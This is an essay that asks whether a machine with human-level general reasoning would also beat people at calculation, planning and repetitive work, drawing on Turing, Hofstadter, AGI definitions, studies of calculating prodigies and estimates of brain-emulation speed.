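# Would a machine that reasons as well as a person also beat people at calculation, planning and repetitive work?

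## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can solve unfamiliar problems across many fields about as well as a person can. There is no agreed test for it. People who write about AGI often expect the first such machine to reason about as well as a person but to calculate, plan and do repetitive work far better than any person, because it would be a computer, and computers are quick and exact and don't get tired.

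The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a confident version of the claim in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). Once computers reach a level of intelligence comparable to that of humans, he wrote, "they will necessarily soar past it". His reason was that a machine could share whatever it had learned with billions of other machines, whereas a person who learns French can't download it to a friend. This is a decent reason to expect that a population of human-level machines would soon know more than any one person, but not that any of them would be good at arithmetic. Kurzweil did appeal to other qualities of machines elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, lists accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity among machines' advantages over brains.

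Katja Grace states the arithmetical version of the claim most plainly in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Grace wrote that if someone had developed a human-level AI at the time, "it would be much better than human-level at arithmetic".

### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the usual reasoning is short:

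1. Digital hardware runs programs fast and accurately.
2. A machine with human-level reasoning would run on digital hardware.
3. So that machine would be fast and accurate at its own tasks.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, though both are easy to accept. Premise 1 is about the hardware, while the conclusion is about the reasoner, meaning the system that understands a problem and decides what to do. The argument also needs the premise that the reasoner can use the hardware's abilities for its own tasks.

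A computer running a weather simulation can add and multiply billions of numbers correctly and still produce a wrong forecast, because its model of the atmosphere is imperfect. Similarly, a program could reason by means of billions of exact operations and still get 7 × 8 wrong if nothing in the program connects the problem it is working on to the circuit that multiplies.

Speed carries over better than accuracy does. Faster hardware makes any given program finish sooner, so the reasoner gets some of the benefit. How much depends on how many operations one step of reasoning costs:

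time per step = operations per step ÷ operations per second

Suppose a reasoner uses a trillion operations for each step, and its hardware performs a hundred trillion a second. Each step then takes a hundredth of a second, which is quick by human standards. But if the step is adding two digits, the reasoner uses a trillion operations for a sum the chip could do in one.

The missing premise could come true in several ways. Engineers could build a calculator into the reasoner itself. The reasoner could also call a separate calculator program, or write a new program and have the computer run it. When it relies on an outside program, the combined system of reasoner and tools beats people at arithmetic. The unaided reasoner, without outside tools, might be no better at sums than before. A fair amount of confusion comes from treating evidence about the hardware or the combined system as evidence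 about the unaided reasoner.

### How strong is "implies"?

When someone claims that human-level reasoning implies superhuman calculation, the word "implies" can carry three quite different loads.

The claim is true by definition if "human-level" already includes being better than people at arithmetic. No experiment could then count against it, but we would also learn nothing about any machine from it. Some common definitions have this effect.

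A much bolder reading is that the claim holds for any mind that runs on a digital computer, whatever its design. Kurzweil's word "necessarily" makes his claim this strong. One coherent counterexample would refute it, and Douglas Hofstadter offered a candidate when he imagined a thinking computer that adds slowly.

The modest reading is that the machines people build to reason as well as a person will probably also beat people at calculation, planning and repetitive work. This version is an empirical claim, and it matters most for forecasting. Grace argues for it without relying on the hardware argument. She points out that skills improve at different rates, so by the time a machine has the full set of human skills, some of them will be far past the human level. Arithmetic should be one of those, since machines passed people at it long ago.

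This is a better argument than the one from hardware, but it works only if all the skills end up in the same system. In 2015 calculators and spreadsheets could do arithmetic better than people, but a reasoning system built later wouldn't automatically have that ability. Somebody would have to connect it to one of those tools, or it would have to learn arithmetic in training.

Some evidence suggests that simple arithmetic does come early. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded GPT-4 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken, on ten broad abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 got no points for solving novel problems on the spot, but it got the one point available for "number facility", the speed and accuracy of basic arithmetic. Simple arithmetic therefore came before general reasoning, as Grace would have predicted. But the sample question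 for number facility is 9 × 10 × 11, which plenty of adults can do in their heads, so full marks don't show that a model beats people at calculation.

### Two definitions of human level

How much of the claim is true by definition depends on the definition used. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Because the definition requires only most tasks, a machine could meet it and still be worse than a schoolchild at long multiplication. The researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks because current models already are, but this is a prediction separate from the definition, and they don't tie it to arithmetic in particular.

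AI Impacts (2014) sets a stricter standard, defining human-level AI as AI that can approximately reproduce everything a human can do. AI Impacts (2022) uses a similar definition, human-level performance across virtually all tasks. Calculating is one of the things people do, so a machine that meets this standard matches people at calculation more or less by definition. The definition doesn't require the machine to beat them, but AI Impacts thinks the first machine to qualify would in practice be much better than a human at many skills. Its reasoning, like Grace's, is that if the weakest skill has to reach the human level, the others will probably be above it.

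The 2022 AI Impacts definition covers a *set* of AI systems that *together* reach the human level, so a system that reasons well but is hopeless at arithmetic could qualify if paired with a calculator. AI Impacts treats this standard as equivalent to "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers. The surveys define that term more strictly: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Unaided" means without human help, so calculators are allowed. By that definition, such machines necessarily calculate better than people. Anyone who reads a survey result with DeepMind's looser standard in mind will mistake this for an established fact about machines, when it only follows from the wording.

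Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They test arithmetic and planning, among other abilities, so a full score would guarantee roughly adult competence at both.

To keep the question open, "human-level general reasoning" has to be defined without including calculation, as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields about as well as a person. It also has to be distinguished from human-level performance at a single task. The LessWrong page *relative ability* recommends against using "human-level AI" as a name for general intelligence, partly because narrow programs have matched or beaten people in many fields without being generally intelligent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

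### The tasks and the four measures

Calculation means getting an exact answer by a fixed procedure, such as long multiplication. Anyone who follows the steps correctly gets the right result, and the number of steps is known in advance.

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. The hard part is the search. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Raw speed helps much less than it does with multiplication, so a good planner has to know which sequences to skip.

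A repetitive task has steps or instances that are nearly the same, such as copying five thousand invoice numbers into a form. No step is difficult, so success depends on avoiding mistakes. The categories overlap, since a very long multiplication is both calculation and repetitive work.

"Surpass" also needs some unpacking, because a machine can beat people on one measure and lose on another. Four measures cover most of what people have in mind:

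- **Speed:** how long the task takes.
- **Error rate:** how often a step, or the final answer, is wrong.
- **Endurance:** how long performance holds up before it gets worse.
- **Cost:** what it takes to get the work done, in money or computing.

A system that multiplies in two seconds and is wrong a third of the time is faster than a person with a pencil but less useful for most purposes. Cost can also change the result of the comparison. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level, and distinguishes "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". The first could arrive well before the second.

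The claim also needs to specify which people the machine is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes definitions of AGI based on outperforming humans for not saying which humans, since whoever makes the claim can then pick a favorable comparison group. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar criticism and includes access to tools among the ways people differ.

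Whether a machine beats people at calculation depends almost entirely on which tools people may use. Almost anyone asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head will fail. With paper, they will need several minutes and may make a mistake. With a phone, they will have the answer in well under a minute, most of it spent typing, and a machine can then beat them on speed but hardly on accuracy. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people allowed to use any tool they can invent could match a superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. They avoid this problem by setting the threshold for AGI at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans.

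Tools can also make the machine look more capable than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a search engine attached to a model can hide the model's unreliable memory, and a calculator can likewise hide unreliable arithmetic. So a fair comparison is between a person and a machine with similar tools.

### Fitts's list

The contrast between flexible people and tireless machines is older than most of computing. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about who does what better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them; in slightly shortened form they run:

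| People surpass machines at | Machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
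| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Calculation and repetitive work are both in the machines' column. Planning is in neither column, and it would be hard to place because it takes both deduction and judgment.

Engineers used the list to divide work between an operator and a machine. De Winter and Dodou interpret the list to mean that the main reason to automate a job is performance, meaning precision, power, speed and cost. Power matters less for thinking than for moving things. Precision, speed and cost correspond to three of the four measures above.

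Fitts and his co-authors limited their claim to "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what machines people would build later. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents, who judged that machines had overtaken people at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured performance, but its results fit the common picture of machines overtaking people one ability at a time.

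The machines in Fitts's right-hand column were designed for particular jobs. People expect AGI to be one machine that gains the abilities in the left-hand column and keeps those in the right-hand one. The missing premise is again that it will keep them.

### Language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers have trained to predict text. Given some text, the computer uses the formula to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This arithmetic is precise enough for predicting text, but it need not include the calculation the user asked for. If the user asks the model to multiply two numbers, it produces the digits of the answer as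 likely continuations of the text, and they can be wrong. Because the picking usually involves some chance, the same question can also get different answers on different tries.

Each piece, called a token, is usually a word, part of a word or a few digits, so a model may take in a long number as several chunks that don't line up with its thousands and millions.

Models do better on many problems when they produce written working, also called chain of thought, before the answer. The computer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens mean more computation. The intermediate results also stay in the text, where the model can use them later, as a person does with a carry digit on paper. Written working still counts as unaided work because every step comes from the model.

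In tool use, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a multiplication or a short program. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A calculator used this way does the arithmetic exactly, but the model still has to call it when needed, enter the right numbers and use the result correctly.

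## Hofstadter's thinking computer that adds slowly

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator often can't tell which is which. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621.

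The right answer is 105721. Turing didn't comment on the mistake, but it's a very human one. Anyone who adds the numbers by hand and forgets to carry the 1 into the hundreds column will get 105621, and half a minute is a believable time for a person to take.

Later in the paper, Turing explained why a machine might answer like this. He took the complaint that machines can't make mistakes to mean that an interrogator could identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator. He also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

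So the machine could add perfectly well and gave the wrong answer on purpose. Turing had some reason to assume it could add. He described digital computers as machines intended to do whatever a human clerk can do by following fixed rules, and he noted that they could usually multiply two ten-digit numbers in a single operation. But a machine that played his game well would also have to discuss sonnets and chess, and he took it for granted that the program doing this could still use the computer's arithmetic.

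Turing did draw a distinction that leaves room for doubt about this. He called it an "error of functioning" when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something its designers didn't intend, and an "error of conclusion" when the machine runs as designed but types something false. A machine with no faulty parts could type "0 = 1" over and over, or it could generalize from experience and sometimes generalize wrongly. Turing didn't ask whether a thinking machine might make this second kind of error in a sum it was trying to get right.

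### The argument from levels

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked why a machine might get Turing's sum wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind could arise from mindless parts, he pointed out that few readers notice the error and listed several possible explanations. The hardware might have failed, the program might have a bug, or the programmer might have planted the mistake as a trick. The program might also have made an honest mistake, one it might not make the next time.

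In a passage called "Ten Questions and Speculations", Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast, and his answer begins "Perhaps not."

People's neurons carry out elaborate computation when they recognize a face or catch a ball, yet nobody can load the prices on a grocery bill into their neurons and read off the total. Hofstadter placed the person at what he called the symbol level, the level of concepts and thoughts, which depends on the neurons but gives no direct access to them. "I think; therefore I have no access to the level where I sum", he wrote, punning on Descartes. An intelligent program would also have levels, with exact circuits at the bottom and concepts at the top, and Hofstadter saw no reason why the concepts should have access to the circuits. He thought it was just as well if they didn't, since a program that could interfere with the circuits doing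 its thinking would scramble its own thoughts.

Two years later he returned to the idea of levels in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a dialogue between three students. One of them, Sandy, adapts a joke by the philosopher Daniel Dennett: cash registers can't really calculate, because they only spin their gears, but they can't really spin their gears either, because they only follow the laws of physics. The joke is aimed at people who think that only the lowest level is real. If calculating and gear-spinning are both real, either can go wrong without the other. Sandy then imagines a program that calculates like a schoolchild. It would get careless, doodle on its paper and be no more reliable than a store clerk adding up a bill by hand. Sandy believes that somebody will eventually write such a program.

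The other half of the 1979 argument is about what it takes to understand a number. In a computer's memory, the number 2 can be just the binary digits 10. For a person, it's also a couple, the dots on a domino, the shape of the numeral, the idea of evenness and a word that sounds like "too". Hofstadter expected an intelligent program to represent 2 in this richer way, and he thought all these associations would slow its adding. A machine that passed Turing's test might therefore add about as slowly as people do, and for similar reasons.

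He also considered remedying this by giving the program a pocket calculator or building one in. He thought the result would combine a reliable but mindless calculator with an intelligent but fallible program. The combination would be no more certain to give right answers than a person using a calculator. Only testing can show how often such a combination makes mistakes.

A machine can also be bad at sums for a different reason, which could easily be confused with Hofstadter's. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company whose new human-level AI can't multiply 317 by 913. The company explains that most people can't do it either. The machine fails because its makers took "human-level" to include human weaknesses, so its failure is part of the specification, much like the planted mistakes in Turing's game, whereas Hofstadter's machine has no deliberate handicap. Yampolskiy uses the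 story to argue that human-level AI and AGI are different things, since he defines an AGI as able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. A machine that couldn't learn to multiply wouldn't be an AGI, but this again follows from how the term is defined.

### Calculation and reasoning in people

Hofstadter relied heavily on the comparison with people. If people fit his description, those who are exceptionally good at calculation should owe their skill to learning rather than to direct access to their neurons. It should also be possible to be very good at arithmetic without being very good at reasoning, or the other way round.

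The best-known test case is Shakuntala Devi, who had performed mental calculations on stage since she was three. Myers, Carey and Szűcs (2017), in *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, report that the psychologist Arthur Jensen saw her find the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds. In 1988, when she was 59, he tested her in his laboratory at Berkeley. She took a standard test of abstract reasoning based on completing patterns, tests of memory for digits, and five tasks that measured how quickly she processed simple information. She showed no exceptional general abilities compared with the many other people who had taken the same tests there.

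Jensen attributed Devi's skill partly to an unusual ability to store things in long-term memory, and partly to the enormous amount of time she spent playing with numbers as a child. Stored knowledge could have helped with her most famous feats. If the 23rd root of a 201-digit number is a whole number, it must lie between about 496 million and 548 million, and the last digit of the 201-digit number determines the last digit of the root. Someone who knows many such facts has much less to work out. Still, Devi was one person, and tests of her speed at 59 may be a poor guide to what she was like at 20.

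*Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* (2019) describes another champion, G.M., a 46-year-old German who had won the mental calculation gold medal at the Mind Sports Olympiad 11 times. He also scored above the 99.9th percentile in both abstract reasoning and mental speed, and the researchers put his IQ above 160. The two cases suggest that outstanding calculation can go with outstanding reasoning but doesn't require it.

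Researchers haven't found any special calculating machinery in brain scans, though they haven't looked very hard. Myers and colleagues also report a study in which Fehr and others scanned one prodigy and 11 ordinary people doing arithmetic. Much the same brain regions were active in both, and Fehr's team concluded that the prodigy's skill probably came from practice. I would expect that result whether or not the prodigy had special machinery, as would most people who saw the problems.

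 They involved numbers of only one or two digits, so nobody needed anything special to solve them.

Savants, people with one extraordinary skill and often serious difficulties elsewhere, are presumably the people most likely to have direct access to their own neurons. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (2014) is a case study of FC, an autistic man who can rapidly add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to four digits in his head, a skill well above his verbal level. He said he does it by converting the numbers to hours, minutes and seconds. As seconds, 1728 is 28 minutes 48 seconds and 2932 is 48 minutes 52 seconds. Together they make 1 hour 17 minutes 40 seconds, which is 4660. The method is unusual, but it works through concepts rather than through direct access to neurons. It also counts a little against Hofstadter's point about baggage, because FC's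 association between numbers and clock time makes him quick.

Calendar calculators, who can name the weekday for almost any date, seem to be similar. According to *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (2013), they learn the skill through an obsessive interest in calendars and pick out patterns such as the 28-year and 400-year cycles in which weekdays repeat. Most known calendar calculators are savants, but the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway could do it too.

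Evidence for the opposite split, good reasoning with poor calculation, comes mostly from people who struggle with arithmetic. Children with developmental dyscalculia have lasting trouble learning arithmetic. *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* (2024) notes that brain damage is very rarely the cause. Clinicians generally don't diagnose dyscalculia when a general intellectual disability explains the trouble, so it's no surprise that many people with the diagnosis reason normally. Still, these cases show that a person can reason normally and calculate poorly.

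Adults can also lose the ability to do arithmetic after a stroke or other brain injury, a condition called acalculia. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (2023) summarizes what was probably the largest study of such patients, by Cappelletti and colleagues. All the patients did well on simple number tasks, even those with damage to the parietal lobes, which are important for understanding numbers. But most of the patients whose damage was confined to one area had trouble calculating, wherever that area was. This separates calculation from a basic grasp of number, but that isn't quite the same as separating it from reasoning.

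*The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) mentions a single patient who comes closer. This patient had semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of facts and meanings, and had largely lost basic arithmetic facts but was outstanding at number Sudoku. Sudoku takes a lot of careful deduction and no adding. Another patient, who had a language disorder and a poor memory for words, did very badly at recalling arithmetic facts but was excellent at deriving them from others, as one might get 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 6 × 6. So a person can lose some parts of calculation and keep others.

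These cases need some care, since calculation sometimes fails only because language or attention has failed. Doctors call this secondary acalculia, as *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances* (2019) explains. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* (2025) found that the vast majority of single-case studies didn't use the standard tests of number ability, so it's hard to compare patients or to say exactly what each had lost.

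None of this means that calculation and reasoning are unrelated in the population. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and arithmetic is no exception. In a study that Myers and colleagues review, Paz-Baruch and others gave five speed tests to 190 high-school students, whom they had sorted by general giftedness and by excellence in mathematics:

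| Group | Students |
|---|---|
| Generally gifted and excellent in mathematics | 41 |
| Generally gifted only | 40 |
| Excellent in mathematics only | 53 |
| Neither | 56 |

The students who were both gifted and excellent in mathematics did best on all five tests. Higher scores in simple arithmetic were associated with general intelligence and, separately, with excellence in mathematics. On three of the other tests, higher scores were associated only with general intelligence. The group sizes reflect how the researchers chose the students, so they don't show how common each combination of giftedness and mathematical excellence is.

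*Professional mathematicians differ from controls in their spatial-numerical associations* (2015) reports a similar pattern. The mathematicians averaged 30.9 on a hard test of abstract reasoning, against 25.3 for the control group, but they didn't react any faster. The comparison included only 43 people with reasoning scores, and it didn't measure how well they calculate. Myers and colleagues say small samples are a problem throughout this field.

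On balance, the two abilities are correlated in people but clearly separable. The correlation probably reflects things that help with both, such as good schooling, good health and the ability to hold several items in mind at once. A machine might share none of these with us, so the correlation is weak evidence about machines.

### How far the argument goes

Hofstadter's argument refutes the strongest version of the claim, that any human-level mind running on a computer must be superhuman at arithmetic. People can reason well even though they can't use the computing power of their own parts, and nothing about silicon rules out a program with the same limitation.

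The argument is much weaker as a prediction about the machines people will build. One problem is that a processor has a circuit for adding long numbers exactly, which an ordinary program can use with a single instruction. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such circuit, so even if somebody could load a grocery bill into their neurons, there's no reason to think the correct total would come out.

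Giving a thinking program access to its circuits is also unlikely to scramble its thoughts. Computers routinely run many programs on the same processor, and the operating system stops them from overwriting one another. Hofstadter was right that randomly rewriting the instructions that make up the program's thinking would be a disaster, but the program could request a sum and get the result without changing those instructions.

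The point about baggage has a similar gap. A rich concept of 2 slows down addition only if the program has to call up every association each time. People adding a column of figures don't usually think about dominoes. A programmer could also attach the plain binary number to the concept as one more association. The program would then pass the binary numbers to the processor, get the sum and attach the usual associations to the answer if it needed them.

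And even a program that did add through its concepts wouldn't have to be slow by human standards. Turing's sum has five columns, so a person who takes 30 seconds spends about six seconds on each. Even the wasteful reasoner described earlier, which uses a trillion operations to add two digits, would finish all five columns in a twentieth of a second. Hofstadter's argument is better at explaining why a thinking machine might make mistakes than why it would take a long time over them. (He wasn't infallible about machines in general. The next question on his list was about chess, and his answer has aged badly.)

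Evolution had no particular reason to give people exact arithmetic, but an engineer who wanted a machine to add well would have good reason to connect its reasoning to its adder. This is easy if the engineer wrote the program and knows where it stores its numbers, but much harder if the program's inner workings came out of training, because nobody may know which part of it stands for 2. Turing expressly wanted his game to be open to machines whose builders couldn't satisfactorily describe how they worked. Language models are such machines, and they have to learn their own ways of adding unless someone gives them a tool, so Hofstadter's picture fits them better than it fits the hand-written programs of his day.

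### A built-in sense for code

The most interesting reply to Hofstadter is that a designed mind could be connected to its computer much more closely than a person is to a pocket calculator. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a proposal of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who suggested giving an AI a "codic cortex", a built-in sense for computer code comparable to the visual cortex for sight.

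A blue cup reflects different light under a yellow lamp than under a red one, but people see it as blue under both because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A codic cortex would do this for programs. Sotala's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute it by calling itself to find the two earlier numbers, while another uses a loop that keeps track of the last two numbers. The programs look different, but a mind with a codic cortex would perceive them as the same piece of code.

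In *What is a codic cortex?*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that the analogy with vision was "intended to be exact". The codic cortex would detect simple features of code, then more complex ones built from them, and make them available for thought. It wouldn't turn goals into finished programs, just as the visual cortex doesn't decide where to walk. He also asked whether a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex". On his account it presumably isn't, because a spreadsheet gives its user answers without changing what the user can perceive.

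The example of vision shows that Hofstadter overstated the human case. People can't use their neurons for whatever they like, but they benefit from an enormous amount of neural computation whenever they open their eyes, and the results arrive as things they see. They have no similar connection for sums. Sotala, who calls the idea speculative, suggests that designers could create new senses for subjects that human senses handle badly. Exact arithmetic would be an easy one, since the processor already does the hard part. A mind with such a sense could see that the answer is 105721 as easily as it sees the color of the cup.

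Arithmetic would be easier than code. Turing proved that no machine can answer every question about what other machines will do, and the same reasoning rules out a method that can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. A codic cortex would therefore have to fail to recognize some matching programs or be fooled now and then, as eyes are by illusions. Addition is limited only by the time and memory needed for very long numbers.

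A sense for number would also remove some of the errors that Hofstadter expected from a person with a calculator, such as pressing the wrong key or not bothering to use the calculator. But it wouldn't help the mind choose which numbers to add. If a grocery bill listed the same carton of milk twice by mistake, the mind could perceive the total instantly and exactly and still pay for one carton too many.

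## A human mind run at higher speed

A brain emulation is a program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to respond as that person would. In a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy, the economist Robin Hanson called such programs uploads and compared making one to porting software. A programmer who knows two languages can translate a program from one to the other line by line without understanding what it does. Similarly, engineers who understood single neurons well enough could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks.

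The emulation is a good test case because, if it works at all, it reasons as well as the person it copies, so anything it does better must come from being digital. As in Hofstadter's argument, it would have no direct access to its chips' exact arithmetic and would have to rely on the times tables that the original person learned at school.

Nobody is close to building a human mind that runs at higher speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the job into scanning a particular brain, to find which neurons connect and how strongly, and working out the rules by which neurons compute. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware. Mapping connections cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and could approach $1 by 2030, but a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. In *CerebroSim*,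 Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of that size on a supercomputer, but they derived its wiring from brain imaging that can't show individual connections, so it doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

### What being digital adds

Three lists cover most of the proposed advantages of digital minds. Sotala groups the advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human biases. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the ten that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Genewein and colleagues list six that grow with computing power, including faster input and output, larger working memory and lossless copying.

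All three lists cover digital minds in general. An emulation would get only some of the advantages on its first day:

| Advantage | Calculation | Planning | Repetitive work | When an emulation gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Faster, with the same slips | More time to think | Faster, with the same slips | At once, on fast enough hardware |
| Parallel capacity | Little help with one sum | More options considered | Little, except through copies | After redesign |
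| Memory | Fewer lost digits | More of the plan in mind | Little | After redesign |
| Copying | Separate checks | Several plans at once | Work shared out | At once |
| Freedom from fatigue | Fewer late slips | Some help on long jobs | Most help | Partly at once, by restarting |
| Self-modification | Possibly exact arithmetic | Better search methods | Possibly fewer slips | After much more research |

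### How much faster?

Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. An emulation wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because the computer has to do a lot of work to imitate one firing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that each firing takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, and conclude that a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They use this figure to illustrate how fast human-style thinking could be, and say explicitly that it isn't an estimate for simulating neurons in detail, which an emulation might well need to do.

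Actual simulations are much slower. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran a standard model of one square millimeter of cortex at a record 22.7 times real time. The model has about 77,000 neurons, each much simpler than a real one. Larger models can run slower than the brain. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, needs about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate 10 seconds of activity. If all the cores share the work, that takes about 16 minutes, roughly 90 times slower than real time.

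Sotala cites an estimate that emulating a brain in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. The supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used peaks at about 2.7 × 10¹⁸, near the bottom of that range. A million-fold speed-up is therefore a very generous assumption, but it's useful for testing the claim about superhuman calculation under favorable conditions.

### Ten digits by ten digits

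Suppose a person needs 300 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, which involves 100 single-digit products and about as many additions. Suppose also that the emulation runs a million times faster than the person and that an ordinary processor does the same multiplication in 3 nanoseconds.

300 seconds ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.3 milliseconds

0.3 milliseconds ÷ 3 nanoseconds = 100,000

The emulation is far faster than any person, but it's 100,000 times slower than a processor doing the sum directly. It still works through the digits one at a time, and the computer has to simulate a great many neurons for each of them. (It would also need virtual paper. If a real pencil stroke took a fifth of a second, the emulation would experience it as more than two days.)

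The emulation would take about 13 seconds at the speed of the record cortex simulation, but over seven hours at the speed of the hemisphere model, far longer than a person with a pencil would need.

The emulation could ask an ordinary program for the answer instead. A reply after 3 nanoseconds would seem to take 3 milliseconds, which is effectively instant. But if the request took a whole millisecond, the wait would feel like 17 minutes, and doing the sum by hand would be quicker. Hanson similarly expected that fast uploads would find computers less valuable and use them less, because computers would seem slower to them.

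Speed doesn't change the error rate per step. If the person gets 1% of these multiplications wrong, so does the emulation. What it does have is time to check. If it does each multiplication twice and the errors are independent, there are three possible results:

- Both answers are right: 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%.
- One is right and one is wrong: 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98%.
- Both are wrong: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

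When the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the emulation can start again. An error gets through only if both runs give the same wrong answer, so at most about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong. A person could do the same, but would need ten minutes per multiplication rather than 0.6 milliseconds, and few people would keep it up for long.

How much repetition helps depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will make the same mistake every time. If half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes like that, repetition can't bring it below 0.5%. Two copies of an emulation that start from the same saved state, receive the same inputs and run on a program with no randomness will have exactly the same thoughts and make all the same mistakes, so the second run is no check on the first. The emulation would do better to multiply the numbers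 in the opposite order or check the answer by division.

How much speed helps with planning depends on how the planner works. With ten possible actions at each step, a brute-force search that runs a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead in the same time. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain. People don't plan by brute force, though, and an emulation running at that speed would get about 2,700 years of thinking time per day. That should help a good deal with a plan that can be worked out by thought alone, but much less with one that depends on experiments, which run in real time.

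It's also unclear what so much thinking would do to a human mind. Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At a million-fold speed-up, an upload would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours.

### Why more chips don't always help

Most recent growth in computing power has come from using more processors at once rather than from making each one faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on what this can do for a fixed job. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided among *n* processors and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

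speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *n*)

Even with unlimited processors, a program can't run more than 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times faster, where *f* is the fraction of its work that can be divided among them. If 95% of the work can be divided, the limit is 20 times. A million-fold speed-up from extra processors alone requires that no more than one millionth of the work be sequential.

The same law applies to a team of emulations that share a sum. Suppose half of the 300 seconds goes on single-digit products, which a hundred emulations can do at the same time, and the other half on adding up the results, which one emulation does alone. If each runs at the original person's speed, the team finishes in 151.5 seconds, only about half the original time. Copying invoice numbers is much easier to divide. A hundred emulations could take fifty invoices each and finish a pile of 5,000 almost a hundred times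 faster than one could.

Adding hardware can even slow a program down, because processors spend time exchanging messages, which Amdahl's formula ignores. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, their speed-up fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6. Each neuron in their model needs very little computation, so keeping the data close together helped more than spreading out the work. They report that brain modelers would like a speed-up of 100. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in a 2012 paper that human-level AI could lead to vastly superhuman AI, but they avoided assuming that faster computers necessarily bring faster thought.

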